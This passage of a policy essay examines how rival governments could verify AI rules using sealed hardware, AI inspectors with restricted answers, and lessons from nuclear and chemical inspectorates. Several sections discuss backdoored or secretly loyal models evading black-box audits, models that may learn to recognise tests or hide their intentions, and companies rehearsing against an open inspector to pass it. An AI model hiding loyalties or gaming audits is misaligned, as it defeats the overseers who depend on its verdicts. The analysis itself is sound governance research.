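Security against states has improved much less clearly. Scher and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that Nvidia had not designed its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. MIRI was still warning in March 2026 that existing chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary physical inspection as usable today. But it cites experts who think the strictest audits, which combine short-notice inspections, hardware attestation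 and destructive testing of sample chips, are not yet feasible.

Faults in the chips themselves are expensive to fix because engineers usually cannot repair them after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Testing alone would be far cheaper, since a few dozen carefully guarded chips could hold even a very large model. Proving that every data centre runs the tested model is the expensive part, which is a good reason to develop devices that work with existing chips.

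Cryptography might one day replace the trusted chip. A company could run the test on its own computers and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the declared model got the declared score. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say that such proofs need so much computation that they suit only narrow uses in AI for now.

### What a signed score proves

Even perfect hardware would prove only that a particular program gave a particular score to a particular model. The signature would be just as valid if the 1,000 questions were too easy or covered the wrong subject. Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to work out whether a rule such as "the model must score below 5%" addresses the danger the governments care about.

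Secrecy also makes an unfair test hard to challenge. The Chinese evaluators could fill their file with harmless school biology questions. The American model would fail by answering them correctly, and the company would see only the bad score. To address this, the evaluators could commit to 2,000 questions. The machine would choose 1,000 at random for the test and show the company the rest. But the disclosed questions could not be used again, and some might be too dangerous to disclose.

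A low score may mean that the test failed to bring out what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced system.

A safety case requires more than a score. Sealed tests could show that a model answered truthfully in 990 situations out of 1,000, but a reviewer would also want to know what happened in the other ten, and whether the company's training method had taught the model to be honest or only to recognise a test. Each new question would depend on the answer to the last, but a program that both sides had approved in advance could cover only the questions its developers had thought of.

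## An AI inspector that reads secrets and reports a verdict

Unlike a fixed test program, a language model can read code it has never seen, follow a clue from one file to the next, and choose each question based on the last answer. Governments could use such a model to help human inspectors, who would still see a company's secrets, or to replace them, so that foreigners would see only the result.

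### Searching the logs for human inspectors

In the whole-lab inspections that Choussat and Khoja describe in AI Frontiers, American and Chinese inspectors inside a company could use AI to search its data for possible violations, which a person would then examine. The inspectors could use the company's own AI agents or outside systems that they trusted.

Suppose a company records a million jobs and messages a week, and ten of them show forbidden work. An AI system that catches 80% of the forbidden items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would give the inspectors about 1,000 items to read, eight of them real violations. A small team could read 1,000 items in a week, but not a million. False alarms would only take up the inspectors' time, because a person would check every flag.

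Missed violations are harder to deal with. If the inspectors also read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged items, they would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding either of the two violations the system missed. They would learn more by adding fake violations to a copy of the records and counting how many the system found.

The company's own AI agents would be quick to set up and would already have information about its systems, but the company trained them and could tell them to overlook things. An outside AI system would avoid this problem, but the company would worry about what it might send back to whoever supplied it. In both cases, foreign inspectors would read the thousand or so items that looked most like forbidden frontier research, which are probably the ones the company most wants to hide.

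### Replacing the inspectors

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed that a capable AI model could act as the trusted third party that two distrustful sides lack. One of their examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely. The business gives the model its code, and the model may answer only "yes" or "no".

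Rival governments could use the same arrangement. Suppose the United States and China have agreed that companies must not penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide its intentions. China wants to know whether an American company has kept to the rule, and the company does not want to show anyone its training code. A sealed AI inspector could work like this:

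1. The two sides agree on a model to act as inspector, the exact question, the files it will read, and the answers it may give, such as "yes", "no" and "unsure".
2. The company publishes a hash of the files, so that it cannot change them once the inspection begins.
3. The two sides load the model, the question and the files into a sealed machine, which uses attestation to prove what it is running.
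4. The inspector finds the code that scores the model's output during training, and follows it through as many other files as necessary.
5. A separate filter releases the inspector's reply only if it is one of the agreed answers.
6. The machine erases everything else.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting such a system. The model must keep no data from one inspection to the next, information must enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the model must be honest and good at the task. For example, they imagine building the model into a chip, checking the chip against its blueprints with X-rays, blocking its radio signals, and cutting the power to wipe its memory. In January 2025, they thought engineers could meet all three conditions only in part.

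A neutral party could run the machine. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run calculations on private data. Such a data centre would be well suited to hosting an AI inspector. The paper estimates that checking AI work in data centres could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

The company could still show the inspector one set of code and run another. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy like the one for tested models. An AI model in secure hardware scores private code for weaknesses, and the hardware ties the score to the code's hash. When the company runs that code, the attestation includes the same hash.

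The hash cannot show that the company handed over everything relevant. A human inspector who noticed a reference to a missing folder could ask about it, but a sealed inspector can only report that it is unsure. The two sides could reduce this problem by checking the files against records that the company does not control, such as hashes of the traffic leaving its data centre.

### Why not use cryptography?

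Cryptographers can already calculate with data that nobody can read, but their methods require an exact mathematical description of the question. Such a description exists for "Is this number below 50?" but not for "Does this code penalise the model for its reasoning?"

In principle, the sides could run a whole language model under encryption, but this is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites a system that takes about five minutes to produce one token with a seven-billion-weight model. At that speed, an inspector would need about three and a half days to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, plus the time to read the code.

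Encryption is more practical for narrow checks. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes an outside auditor that checks an AI agent's actions without seeing them. The user's side turns each proposed action into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditor measures how similar the encrypted numbers are to reference examples, and only the user's side can decrypt the result. Such an auditor might identify known kinds of forbidden behaviour, but it could not trace an unfamiliar training method through a company's code.

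A sealed AI inspector can handle such a task, but its guarantees are weaker than encryption's. The security of encryption depends on mathematical problems that experts have failed to solve for decades. Shumailov and colleagues describe their guarantees as more heuristic, because they depend on how a model behaves, and nobody can state precisely what would count as a correct answer to a loosely worded question.

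### Reading and forgetting

The idea of an AI system that reads secrets and then forgets them came from research on markets. A buyer cannot judge the value of information without reading it, but has no need to pay after reading it. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tried to solve this problem with AI buyers. They built a simulated market that sold passages from 725 research papers. A language model generated questions for the buyers to answer, and the researchers kept the best 110. An AI buyer could read a passage before deciding whether to pay. If it declined, the market deleted the passage from the buyer's memory.

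In one experiment, the buyers chose among three passages, one of which answered the question. When they could read the passages instead of just the titles, GPT-4 bought only the right passage about 17% more often, Llama 2 about 18% and GPT-3.5 about 5%. The order of the passages also affected what the buyers chose, which would be a worrying weakness in an inspector.

The market's software deleted the passages, so the models did not have to be trusted to forget them. A sealed inspector would also need software to delete the secrets it reads, because an instruction not to remember them should not be relied on.

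*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, a reply from April 2026, argues that this solution has a gap, because an AI buyer may lack other facts that its owner knows and that affect what the information is worth. Similarly, in an inspection, Chinese intelligence might know that a harmless-looking piece of American code belongs to a cyberweapon, while the inspector would not. China could load what it knows into the sealed machine along with its question, but it would then be trusting the machine with its own secrets too.

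### How much the answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve a list of possibilities. Suppose Chinese engineers have worked out that an American company's secret design depends on twenty choices, each with two options. Twenty answers, one about each choice, would identify the actual design among the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible ones. Agreeing on the questions in advance would not prevent this, because all twenty can be written before any are answered.

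The same twenty answers would reveal very little about a method the engineers had never imagined, because a 50-kilobyte description of it contains 400,000 bits, 20,000 times as many as the answers. A fixed form of answer therefore protects original ideas much better than it protects choices from a known list. This is a limitation because much of what a leading company knows may be which of many published methods work best at large scale.

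*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes a design that limits the number of questions put to a sealed AI auditor. The auditor may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. Rowstron points out that this is far too little to extract a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key. But 80 bits could in theory identify one design among about 10²⁴, so the limit would not protect a secret design that the rival could include in a list of possible designs. Repeated sessions would reveal more.

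Restricting what the questions can be about would probably help more than limiting how many can be asked. The company could be allowed to refuse any question about its design that had no bearing on a rule. If a company had to satisfy twenty rules, the inspector could also check each one separately but release a single verdict on all of them, which would reveal one bit instead of twenty.

### What a pass or a failure proves

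Inspectors make mistakes, so a verdict changes the probability of a violation but does not settle the matter. Suppose 10% of projects break the rules. The inspector catches 80% of these and wrongly fails 5% of the projects that follow the rules. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that break the rules | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Projects that follow the rules | 855 | 45 | 900 |
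| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 projects that pass, 20 break the rules, so a project that passes has a 2.3% chance of being in violation. Of the 125 that fail, 80 break the rules, so one that fails has a 64% chance. A failure would be a good reason to investigate a company, but more than a third of the companies that failed would be innocent, so it would be a poor reason to punish one.

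A government that approved 100 projects, each with a 2.3% risk of being a violation, would have to expect about two violations. That might be tolerable for a rule about keeping records, but it is harder to accept if a violation could lead to a catastrophe.

The governments would also have to know the inspector's error rates. To measure these, each side could prepare projects with hidden violations for the inspector to examine. If it caught 80 out of 100, its true detection rate for such violations would probably be between 72% and 88%. But the rate might be much lower for a violation that a state had spent years learning to conceal.

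### How accurate and discreet AI auditors are

Early results were poor. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, with each point in one of three colours. The model had to determine whether the colouring was correct, meaning that no two linked points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It recognised 14% of the correct colourings, and 83% of the colourings it labelled correct were correct.

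The published figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so the model's approval raised the probability that a colouring was correct by only about 10 percentage points, to 83%. The researchers noticed that the model did better at writing a program to check the colours, which suggests that an inspector should use ordinary software for exact questions and its own judgement for the rest.

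Rowstron's more recent test is closer to a real inspection. It used 21 computer science papers and treated their published code as secret. One AI agent had the paper and broke each broad question into smaller true-or-false ones. A second agent, the auditor, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to search the code and answer them. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes.

Two of the five broad questions asked whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the published results. The expected answer was always "yes", and the system gave it in 37 of 42 cases. When Rowstron examined the other five, the system seemed right not to have answered "yes". Rowstron then gave the system the wrong paper for each codebase, and it correctly answered "no" all 42 times.

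However, a randomly chosen wrong paper is easy to spot, while a company breaking a treaty would show the inspector code that was almost right. Encouragingly, the auditor did catch one subtler problem. Rowstron's draft paper described limits on the number of questions, and the auditor noticed that Rowstron had not yet added them to the code.

The other three questions, such as whether the code was good enough for commercial use, needed more judgement. Swapping the papers changed 18 of the 63 answers, even though none of these questions was about the paper. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases. Many safety decisions would also be borderline, and a government would not want approval of a dangerous model to depend on something irrelevant in the inspector's instructions.

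These results provide little evidence about whether the auditor can keep secrets. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary secure hardware and only imitated it, and the auditor sent the code it read to Google's model over the internet. A smaller model could run entirely inside the sealed machine, but Rowstron expects it to be less capable.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* has better evidence on whether models leak secrets. Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version of Shumailov's idea, using real secure hardware and three models with seven to nine billion weights. The models answered questions about private documents in their own words. When the questioner tried to extract the secrets, the unprotected models revealed them in 49% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the task.

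Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if it revealed too much. These measures reduced the leaks to between 0% and 4%. The models lost up to about five percentage points on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Checking an answer took about nine seconds, and rewriting it took another 29.

Even a low leak rate adds up. If each answer had a 3% chance of revealing a secret, independently of the others, 40 answers would have a 70% chance of revealing at least one. The system was also told beforehand which names and facts to protect, whereas an inspector reading a new training method would have to work out which parts were secret. For a company with valuable secrets, an inspector limited to a short list of permitted answers is much safer than one that writes freely and tries not to reveal them.

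An inspector can also reveal its own side's secrets through its choice of files. In Rowstron's design, the company's computer supplies each file on request, so the company can see what the auditor is interested in. Duddu and He avoid this by having the model read every record in the same order. An observer who saw which records a normal search opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time, compared with 5% in their design. But their models needed about two to three seconds per record, so reading a million records on one machine would take at least three weeks.

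### Who trains the inspector

Everything so far assumes that the inspector is honest. China would worry that an inspector trained by an American company would overlook American violations, and the United States would worry that one trained by a Chinese company would fail American projects to slow them down.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe two ways to corrupt a model. A backdoor makes it misbehave when a particular signal appears, such as a phrase hidden in a file. A secret loyalty makes it serve someone's interests in many situations without a signal. They think states are among the most likely attackers, and report research in which 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of several sizes.

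A list of permitted answers would limit a disloyal inspector to leaking a bit or two of information per answer, but it wouldn't ensure that the answers were true. A single false "yes" could get a dangerous project approved, so the two governments should worry even more about whether the inspector is honest than about whether it keeps secrets.

Questioning the inspector is unlikely to expose a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to secretly favour a particular politician in some conversations and behave normally in others. Auditors who could only talk to the models found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about, and even then they usually failed. Petri, an AI system that audits other models automatically, did little better. An AI inspector looking for hidden loyalties in a rival's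 new model would probably have the same difficulty.

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data, and some of the examples it rated most suspicious had been planted. But the samples were very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data. They did not test methods that examine a model's internals, though they cite earlier studies in which such methods uncovered hidden objectives that questioning had not revealed.

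The two governments could use all these methods on an inspector, because it does not need to contain any secrets. It could be an open model, with weights and training data that both sides can study for as long as they like. They could choose the data together, watch the training run and repeat parts of it. Neither government would allow nearly as much scrutiny of its own frontier models.

Even so, Banerjee and Aarne think that certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible, and they judge all the main defences underdeveloped. Shumailov and colleagues also point out that anyone with a copy of an open inspector can study its weaknesses in private. A company could therefore rehearse its inspection many times, changing how it presented its files until it passed. The governments could make this harder by approving several inspectors and choosing one at random after the company had published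 the hash of its files.

Rowstron relies on deterrence to stop companies from misleading the auditor. The system makes a signed record of everything the auditor reads, so a company that planted misleading material would leave evidence. But the company holds this record and would normally show it only if a court ordered it to. The possibility of a court order might deter a business with a contract to lose, but a state helping its own company to cheat could refuse to hand over the record.

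### Two inspectors or one

Each government could instead train its own inspector and put both in the sealed machine. The table below shows what would happen if both inspectors had the error rates from the earlier example and erred independently.

| Rule | Violations caught | False alarms | Chance of a violation after a pass | Chance of a violation after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 80% | 5% | 2.3% | 64% |
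| A project passes only if both pass it | 96% | 9.8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| A project fails only if both fail it | 64% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 97% |

If two AI inspectors made mistakes independently, requiring both to pass a project would make a pass much more convincing. The real improvement would be smaller, because language models learn from much of the same text and would tend to miss the same things, and a second inspector adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first.

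Disloyalty matters more than error here. Suppose approval requires both inspectors to pass a project. If the American inspector passes every American project, the Chinese inspector's verdict decides, so China is no worse off than with only its own inspector. But if the Chinese inspector fails every American project, none is ever approved. If rejection instead requires both inspectors to fail a project, an American inspector that passes every American project could protect every American violation.

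A sensible compromise would be to accept the verdict when the AI inspectors agree and send the case to human inspectors when they don't. If the AI inspectors are honest and independent, human inspectors would see the secrets of about 12% of projects, and about 27% of those projects would be violations. If one government's AI inspector disagreed far more often than the error rates predicted, the other government would have grounds to suspect it.

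One open inspector is better if both sides believe they can find a hidden loyalty by studying the model. Otherwise, two national inspectors are better, because each side can rely on a model it trained. But each side would then have to let its rival's model read its secrets, and would depend on the sealed machine and the filter to keep those secrets from leaking.

### A verdict without reasons

The same verdict can lead two governments to opposite conclusions. Suppose Washington thinks that 2% of American projects break the rules, while Beijing thinks that 30% do. With the error rates given earlier, Washington would put the chance of a violation at 25% after a failure, and Beijing would put it at 87%. The Americans could reasonably call the result a false alarm while the Chinese called it proof. After a pass, Washington would put the chance at 0.4% and Beijing at 8%. A one-word verdict could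 not bring them closer together, though a person who explained the finding might.

Reasons matter even more when a question requires judgement. In the continual-learning dispute in *AI 2040*, American and Chinese regulators see the same research and disagree about whether the technique is too dangerous. An inspector that only answered "unsafe" would hide this disagreement, because someone would have had to tell it beforehand how much risk to accept. The governments would then argue about the wording of its instructions, probably before they knew what kind of technique it would judge.

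The METR evaluator in *Total research transparency would be nice* thinks the science of making AI systems safe is even less mature than the understanding of what they can do, so a fixed list of questions could easily miss a danger. The governments could tell the inspector to report any serious danger, but they would then have to trust its judgement of what counts as serious without seeing how it reached its conclusion.

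A verdict without reasons would be easier to accept if it concerned a narrow rule. For example, whether a company trained its model on the model's own written reasoning does not depend on how much risk a government will tolerate. A government could base a decision on several such verdicts, as a judge can rely on a laboratory's finding without repeating the test.

The inspector could also give a reason from a list both sides had approved, such as "the records are incomplete" or "the model behaved differently when it recognised a test". With sixteen possible reasons, this would reveal at most four more bits. The other government could use the reason to decide what to ask next, but not to check whether the inspector was right.

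Rowstron's auditor writes a full explanation, but encrypts it so that only the inspected company can read it. A company that failed could correct the problem, or publish the explanation to show that the auditor had made a mistake. The encrypted explanation is much less useful to the other government. China could not find out why an American project had passed, and the company would have no reason to reveal an explanation that made the pass look doubtful.

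The machine could encrypt the explanation and split the key between the two governments, so that neither could read it alone. The governments could agree to open it whenever the inspectors disagreed or a project involved an especially serious risk. However, the explanation would probably describe parts of the company's method, so they would need a reader whom both trusted to understand it and keep it secret.

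## International inspectorates and the secrets of their hosts

International inspectorates already examine confidential information on behalf of governments that distrust one another. The IAEA checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, and had inspection agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work in chemical plants. Both have had to establish facts inside buildings whose owners want to hide most of what is there, though neither decides whether a project is safe enough to go ahead.

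### What nuclear inspectors may see

Most countries without nuclear weapons have an agreement with the IAEA based on a model text from the early 1970s. Under that text, the agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to staff who need it and to its Board of Governors, but only as far as its work requires. Governments sit on the Board, so a rival could still learn some of this information. A later protocol, which the UK government (2018) also signed, extends the duty to technological secrets.

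The model text also limits inspectors to requesting the minimum information they need. If a state considers a design document especially sensitive, inspectors have to read it on the state's premises and the agency gets no copy. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) suggests keeping such papers in a store on the site under two seals, one from the agency and one from the state, so that neither can open it unnoticed. A state can also ask for a boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors then measure what crosses the boundary without examining the step itself.

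Each state approves the individual inspectors who will work there, and can withdraw its approval at any time. The agency must then propose someone else. If a state refuses so many people that inspections suffer, the head of the agency can take the matter to the Board.

This veto keeps out suspected spies, but a state can also use it to remove the inspectors who know most. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He accepted that the agreement formally permitted this.

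A two-country AI agreement could borrow the model text's procedure for settling disputes. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either side fails to name anyone within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to do so, so neither can block the tribunal by refusing to name an arbitrator. However, the tribunal cannot overrule a finding by the Board that the agency is unable to verify a state's declarations.

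### The compromise over centrifuges

Centrifuges caused the hardest dispute about secrecy. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out uranium-235, the form that power stations and bombs need. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant connects thousands of them with pipes into groups called cascades. Reactor fuel usually contains up to 5% uranium-235 and bombs about 90%, and the same machines can produce both. Inspectors therefore want to see how the pipes connect the machines, but the owners want to keep the machines' design secret.

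In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the operator of the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused inspectors' request to enter. The inspectors could work outside, but from there they could not rule out that the plant was making weapons-grade uranium.

Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the project that resolved this. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began talks with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The talks, known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, finished in February 1983.

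Even allies struggled to agree on a common position. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) shows this from released government files on Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which were partners in the same enrichment venture. By late 1981, disagreement about access had delayed a common approach for more than ten years, and the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors.

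The six countries settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls, where they could weigh and sample the uranium going in and coming out. Occasionally they would ask to enter a hall without warning, and the operator would have to let them in within two hours. That was long enough to cover a sensitive part but probably too short to put back pipes that someone had rearranged to make weapons-grade uranium.

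Inside the hall, inspectors would use an instrument that gave a yes-or-no answer, much like the warhead machines. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* says the instrument was meant to check that the gas contained less than 20% uranium-235. The same rules were to apply to every country with the technology, so no company had to fear easier inspections for its competitors.

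The participants never agreed on whether inspectors should look for undeclared material. The United States thought they should, while West Germany and Japan disagreed. Leaving this open made a technical agreement possible but left a gap. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed*, list three ways to cheat at an enrichment plant. The operator could enrich uranium beyond the declared level, steal declared uranium, or secretly feed in extra uranium and take out the extra product. The 1983 approach dealt with the first two but not the third.

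The third would be a serious violation even if the extra product were only reactor fuel. Enriching uranium to 5% takes nearly four fifths of the work needed to reach 90%, so a small hidden plant could do the rest.

The IAEA later moved to close the gap with random inspections and an electronic "mailbox". The operator records each cylinder of uranium in the mailbox, cannot change the entry afterwards, and keeps the cylinder in place for an agreed time. If inspectors arrive during that time and find an unrecorded cylinder, they have caught a violation. A trial at a German plant worked, but it came more than twenty years after the original compromise.

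Accounting has also become less reliable as plants have grown. At a plant that receives 38,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, figures accurate to 0.2% will typically be out by about 76 kilograms. The IAEA's threshold for concern about a bomb is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. To avoid false accusations, the agency treats a discrepancy as a diversion only when it reaches three times the typical error, according to *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010).

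An operator that stole 76 kilograms would therefore have only about a 2% chance of setting off the alarm, if the errors follow the usual bell curve. One that stole three times as much would have a 50% chance. Several existing plants are larger and have correspondingly larger errors. *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2017) found from simulations that detecting misuse quickly at such plants was still difficult. It recommends instruments that measure continuously without an inspector present, provided they almost never give false alarms.

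Owners have become more willing to help develop such instruments. Urenco (2024), which runs Almelo, announced a centre at its British site where the IAEA could test equipment and train people. Testing on a real site should produce better instruments, but the inspected company will also learn much about the instruments' weaknesses.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

Brazil reopened the argument in 2004, when it was preparing to start a centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Inspectors visited in February and March. According to Agência Brasil, the state news agency, the government said they could see everything except the centrifuges, which Brazil had put a screen around.

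According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Brazil's government said that its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could copy them if inspectors saw them. Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around the plant.

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that this would not be enough, because the centrifuges behind the screen might have a second, hidden supply of uranium. The Hexapartite project had left the same gap. Brazil's claim that its centrifuges were "30% more efficient" made the gap more worrying. If that meant 30% more enrichment from the same number of machines, inspectors who relied on older designs would underestimate how much the plant could secretly produce.

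Others suspected a different motive for the secrecy. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding technology it had obtained covertly, possibly a Urenco design. Brazil insisted that the technology was entirely its own. The inspections could not settle this, because the screens would have hidden the technology whatever its origin.

Both sides compromised in October. Brazil offered to show the pipes and valves while keeping other parts behind panels. The head of its nuclear commission said that the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access", the Arms Control Association reported. Three inspectors came on 19 October to see whether they could work under these conditions, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They returned on 16 November. Ten days later, MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree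 on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that the agency had allowed the plant to start with small amounts of uranium. The plant opened in May 2006. Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* recounts the dispute.

The settlement worked because the inspectors mainly needed to see the pipes rather than the machines Brazil mainly wanted to hide. They could look for a pipe that should not be there, but they could not follow one behind a panel.

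### Rivals who inspect each other

Brazil already had a second set of inspectors. Brazil and Argentina were long-standing rivals that had both run secret nuclear programmes. In 1991, they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA has inspected both countries alongside ABACC since 1994.

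ABACC has Argentines inspect Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, although a suspicious host would normally refuse such inspectors. An Argentine engineer knows how a government like Brazil's might hide something and has a strong reason to look for it. Because the inspections are reciprocal, both sides also have a reason to behave well. The sealed AI campus with American and Chinese auditors would rely on the same incentives.

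ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2016) describes a history of "issues far from simple" that ended well. An inspectorate is likely to judge itself favourably, but the arrangement has lasted. Its weakness is that two neighbours might both prefer to overlook something, for example if each wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb. The IAEA reduces this risk by drawing its own conclusions. An AI inspectorate run only by the United States and China would have no outsider to do the same.

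ABACC also began when Argentina and Brazil were both moving away from military rule and neither was far ahead of the other. Exchanging inspectors is fairer between equals than between a leader and a country that wants to catch up.

### Managed access in chemical plants

Chemical inspectors face a harder problem than nuclear ones because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. They have to enter commercial factories that may contain valuable trade secrets but nothing illegal. While governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, Greco compared its draft rules with those of the IAEA and other arms agreements in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

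Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, even an undeclared one. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The suspected country therefore cannot block the visit alone, whereas it could under MIRI's draft AI agreement.

In return, the host gets managed access, which Britain and Norway also rehearsed for warhead inspections. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking for specific banned or controlled substances. It may ask inspectors to visit only some of the buildings, provided the inspectors choose which ones. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides has no banned purpose, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting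 an inspector look in from the doorway.

Choosing buildings at random protects the host's secrets better than it catches violations. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If one building contains a chemical weapon, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If four do, the chance of choosing at least one rises to about 72%. The method therefore works well against large programmes but often misses small ones.

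OPCW staff must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If somebody leaks a secret, the director-general must investigate and can discipline the person responsible. In serious cases, the director-general can also lift the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The organisation itself is not liable, so a company that lost a secret recipe would have to pursue the inspector. These penalties probably deter carelessness more than espionage, since a spy's own government is unlikely to prosecute.

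The United States added its own protections in its 1998 law on the convention. No sample that inspectors collect in the country may go to a foreign laboratory, because a laboratory could test it for much more than banned chemicals and work out how a company makes its products. But other governments would then have to rely on the equipment inspectors bring or on laboratories in the country they suspect. The convention gives members no right to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, but the law lets the president do so, and any other country could use the same excuse.

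No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspections have shown that companies can tolerate the OPCW's rules, but nobody knows whether inspectors working under managed access would catch a government determined to hide something.

### How UNSCOM lost its standing

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had far greater powers. The Security Council created it in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, to find the country's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and oversee their destruction. Iraq had no veto over the inspectors. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and often went on paying them, and the United States supplied a U-2 spy plane.

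This dependence made UNSCOM better at its job. Iraq moved documents and equipment before inspectors arrived, so the commission needed intelligence as well as visits. Information from governments and suppliers helped it expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied until 1995. Former officials, including the American inspector Scott Ritter, have confirmed that UNSCOM also secretly listened to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding things. UNSCOM could not decode everything itself, so it turned to friendly intelligence agencies for help.

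In January 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the eavesdropping to gather intelligence for itself. In March, the *Post* reported that American agents had hidden their own equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission.

These reports relied largely on unnamed officials. The US government said it had helped UNSCOM to disarm Iraq, not to undermine the regime. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied that he had let any country use it for spying. But in 2002 his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including to locate Saddam Hussein. It is well established that UNSCOM collected intelligence with American help, and quite likely that American agencies used some of it for other ends. The claim that it helped them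 choose bombing targets is still unproven.

The reports supported what Iraq had been saying for years and made UNSCOM much harder to defend in the Security Council. The commission had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. In December 1999, the council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors would be United Nations employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that the new body give them no information in return.

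Blix's rule is sensible for AI inspectors too, but it would be hard to enforce. An AI inspectorate might have to borrow experts from American companies and run its tests on American chips. China would reasonably ask whether the experts or the chips were passing information to someone else.

### The price of neutrality

Each measure that makes inspectors acceptable to their hosts also makes violations easier to miss. Most would cost more in AI.

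| Measure | Cost in detection so far | Likely cost in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff from many countries | Less help from national intelligence agencies | Inspectors fall behind the companies they inspect |
| Host's veto over individuals | The host can remove the best inspectors | Few experts remain if each side refuses the other's nationals |
| Agreed instruments and routes | Inspectors miss what nobody planned for, such as undeclared uranium | A new training method may fit none of the agreed tests |
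| Strict secrecy, with penalties | Fewer colleagues can check an inspector's findings | The same, and an idea is hard to trace once it leaks |

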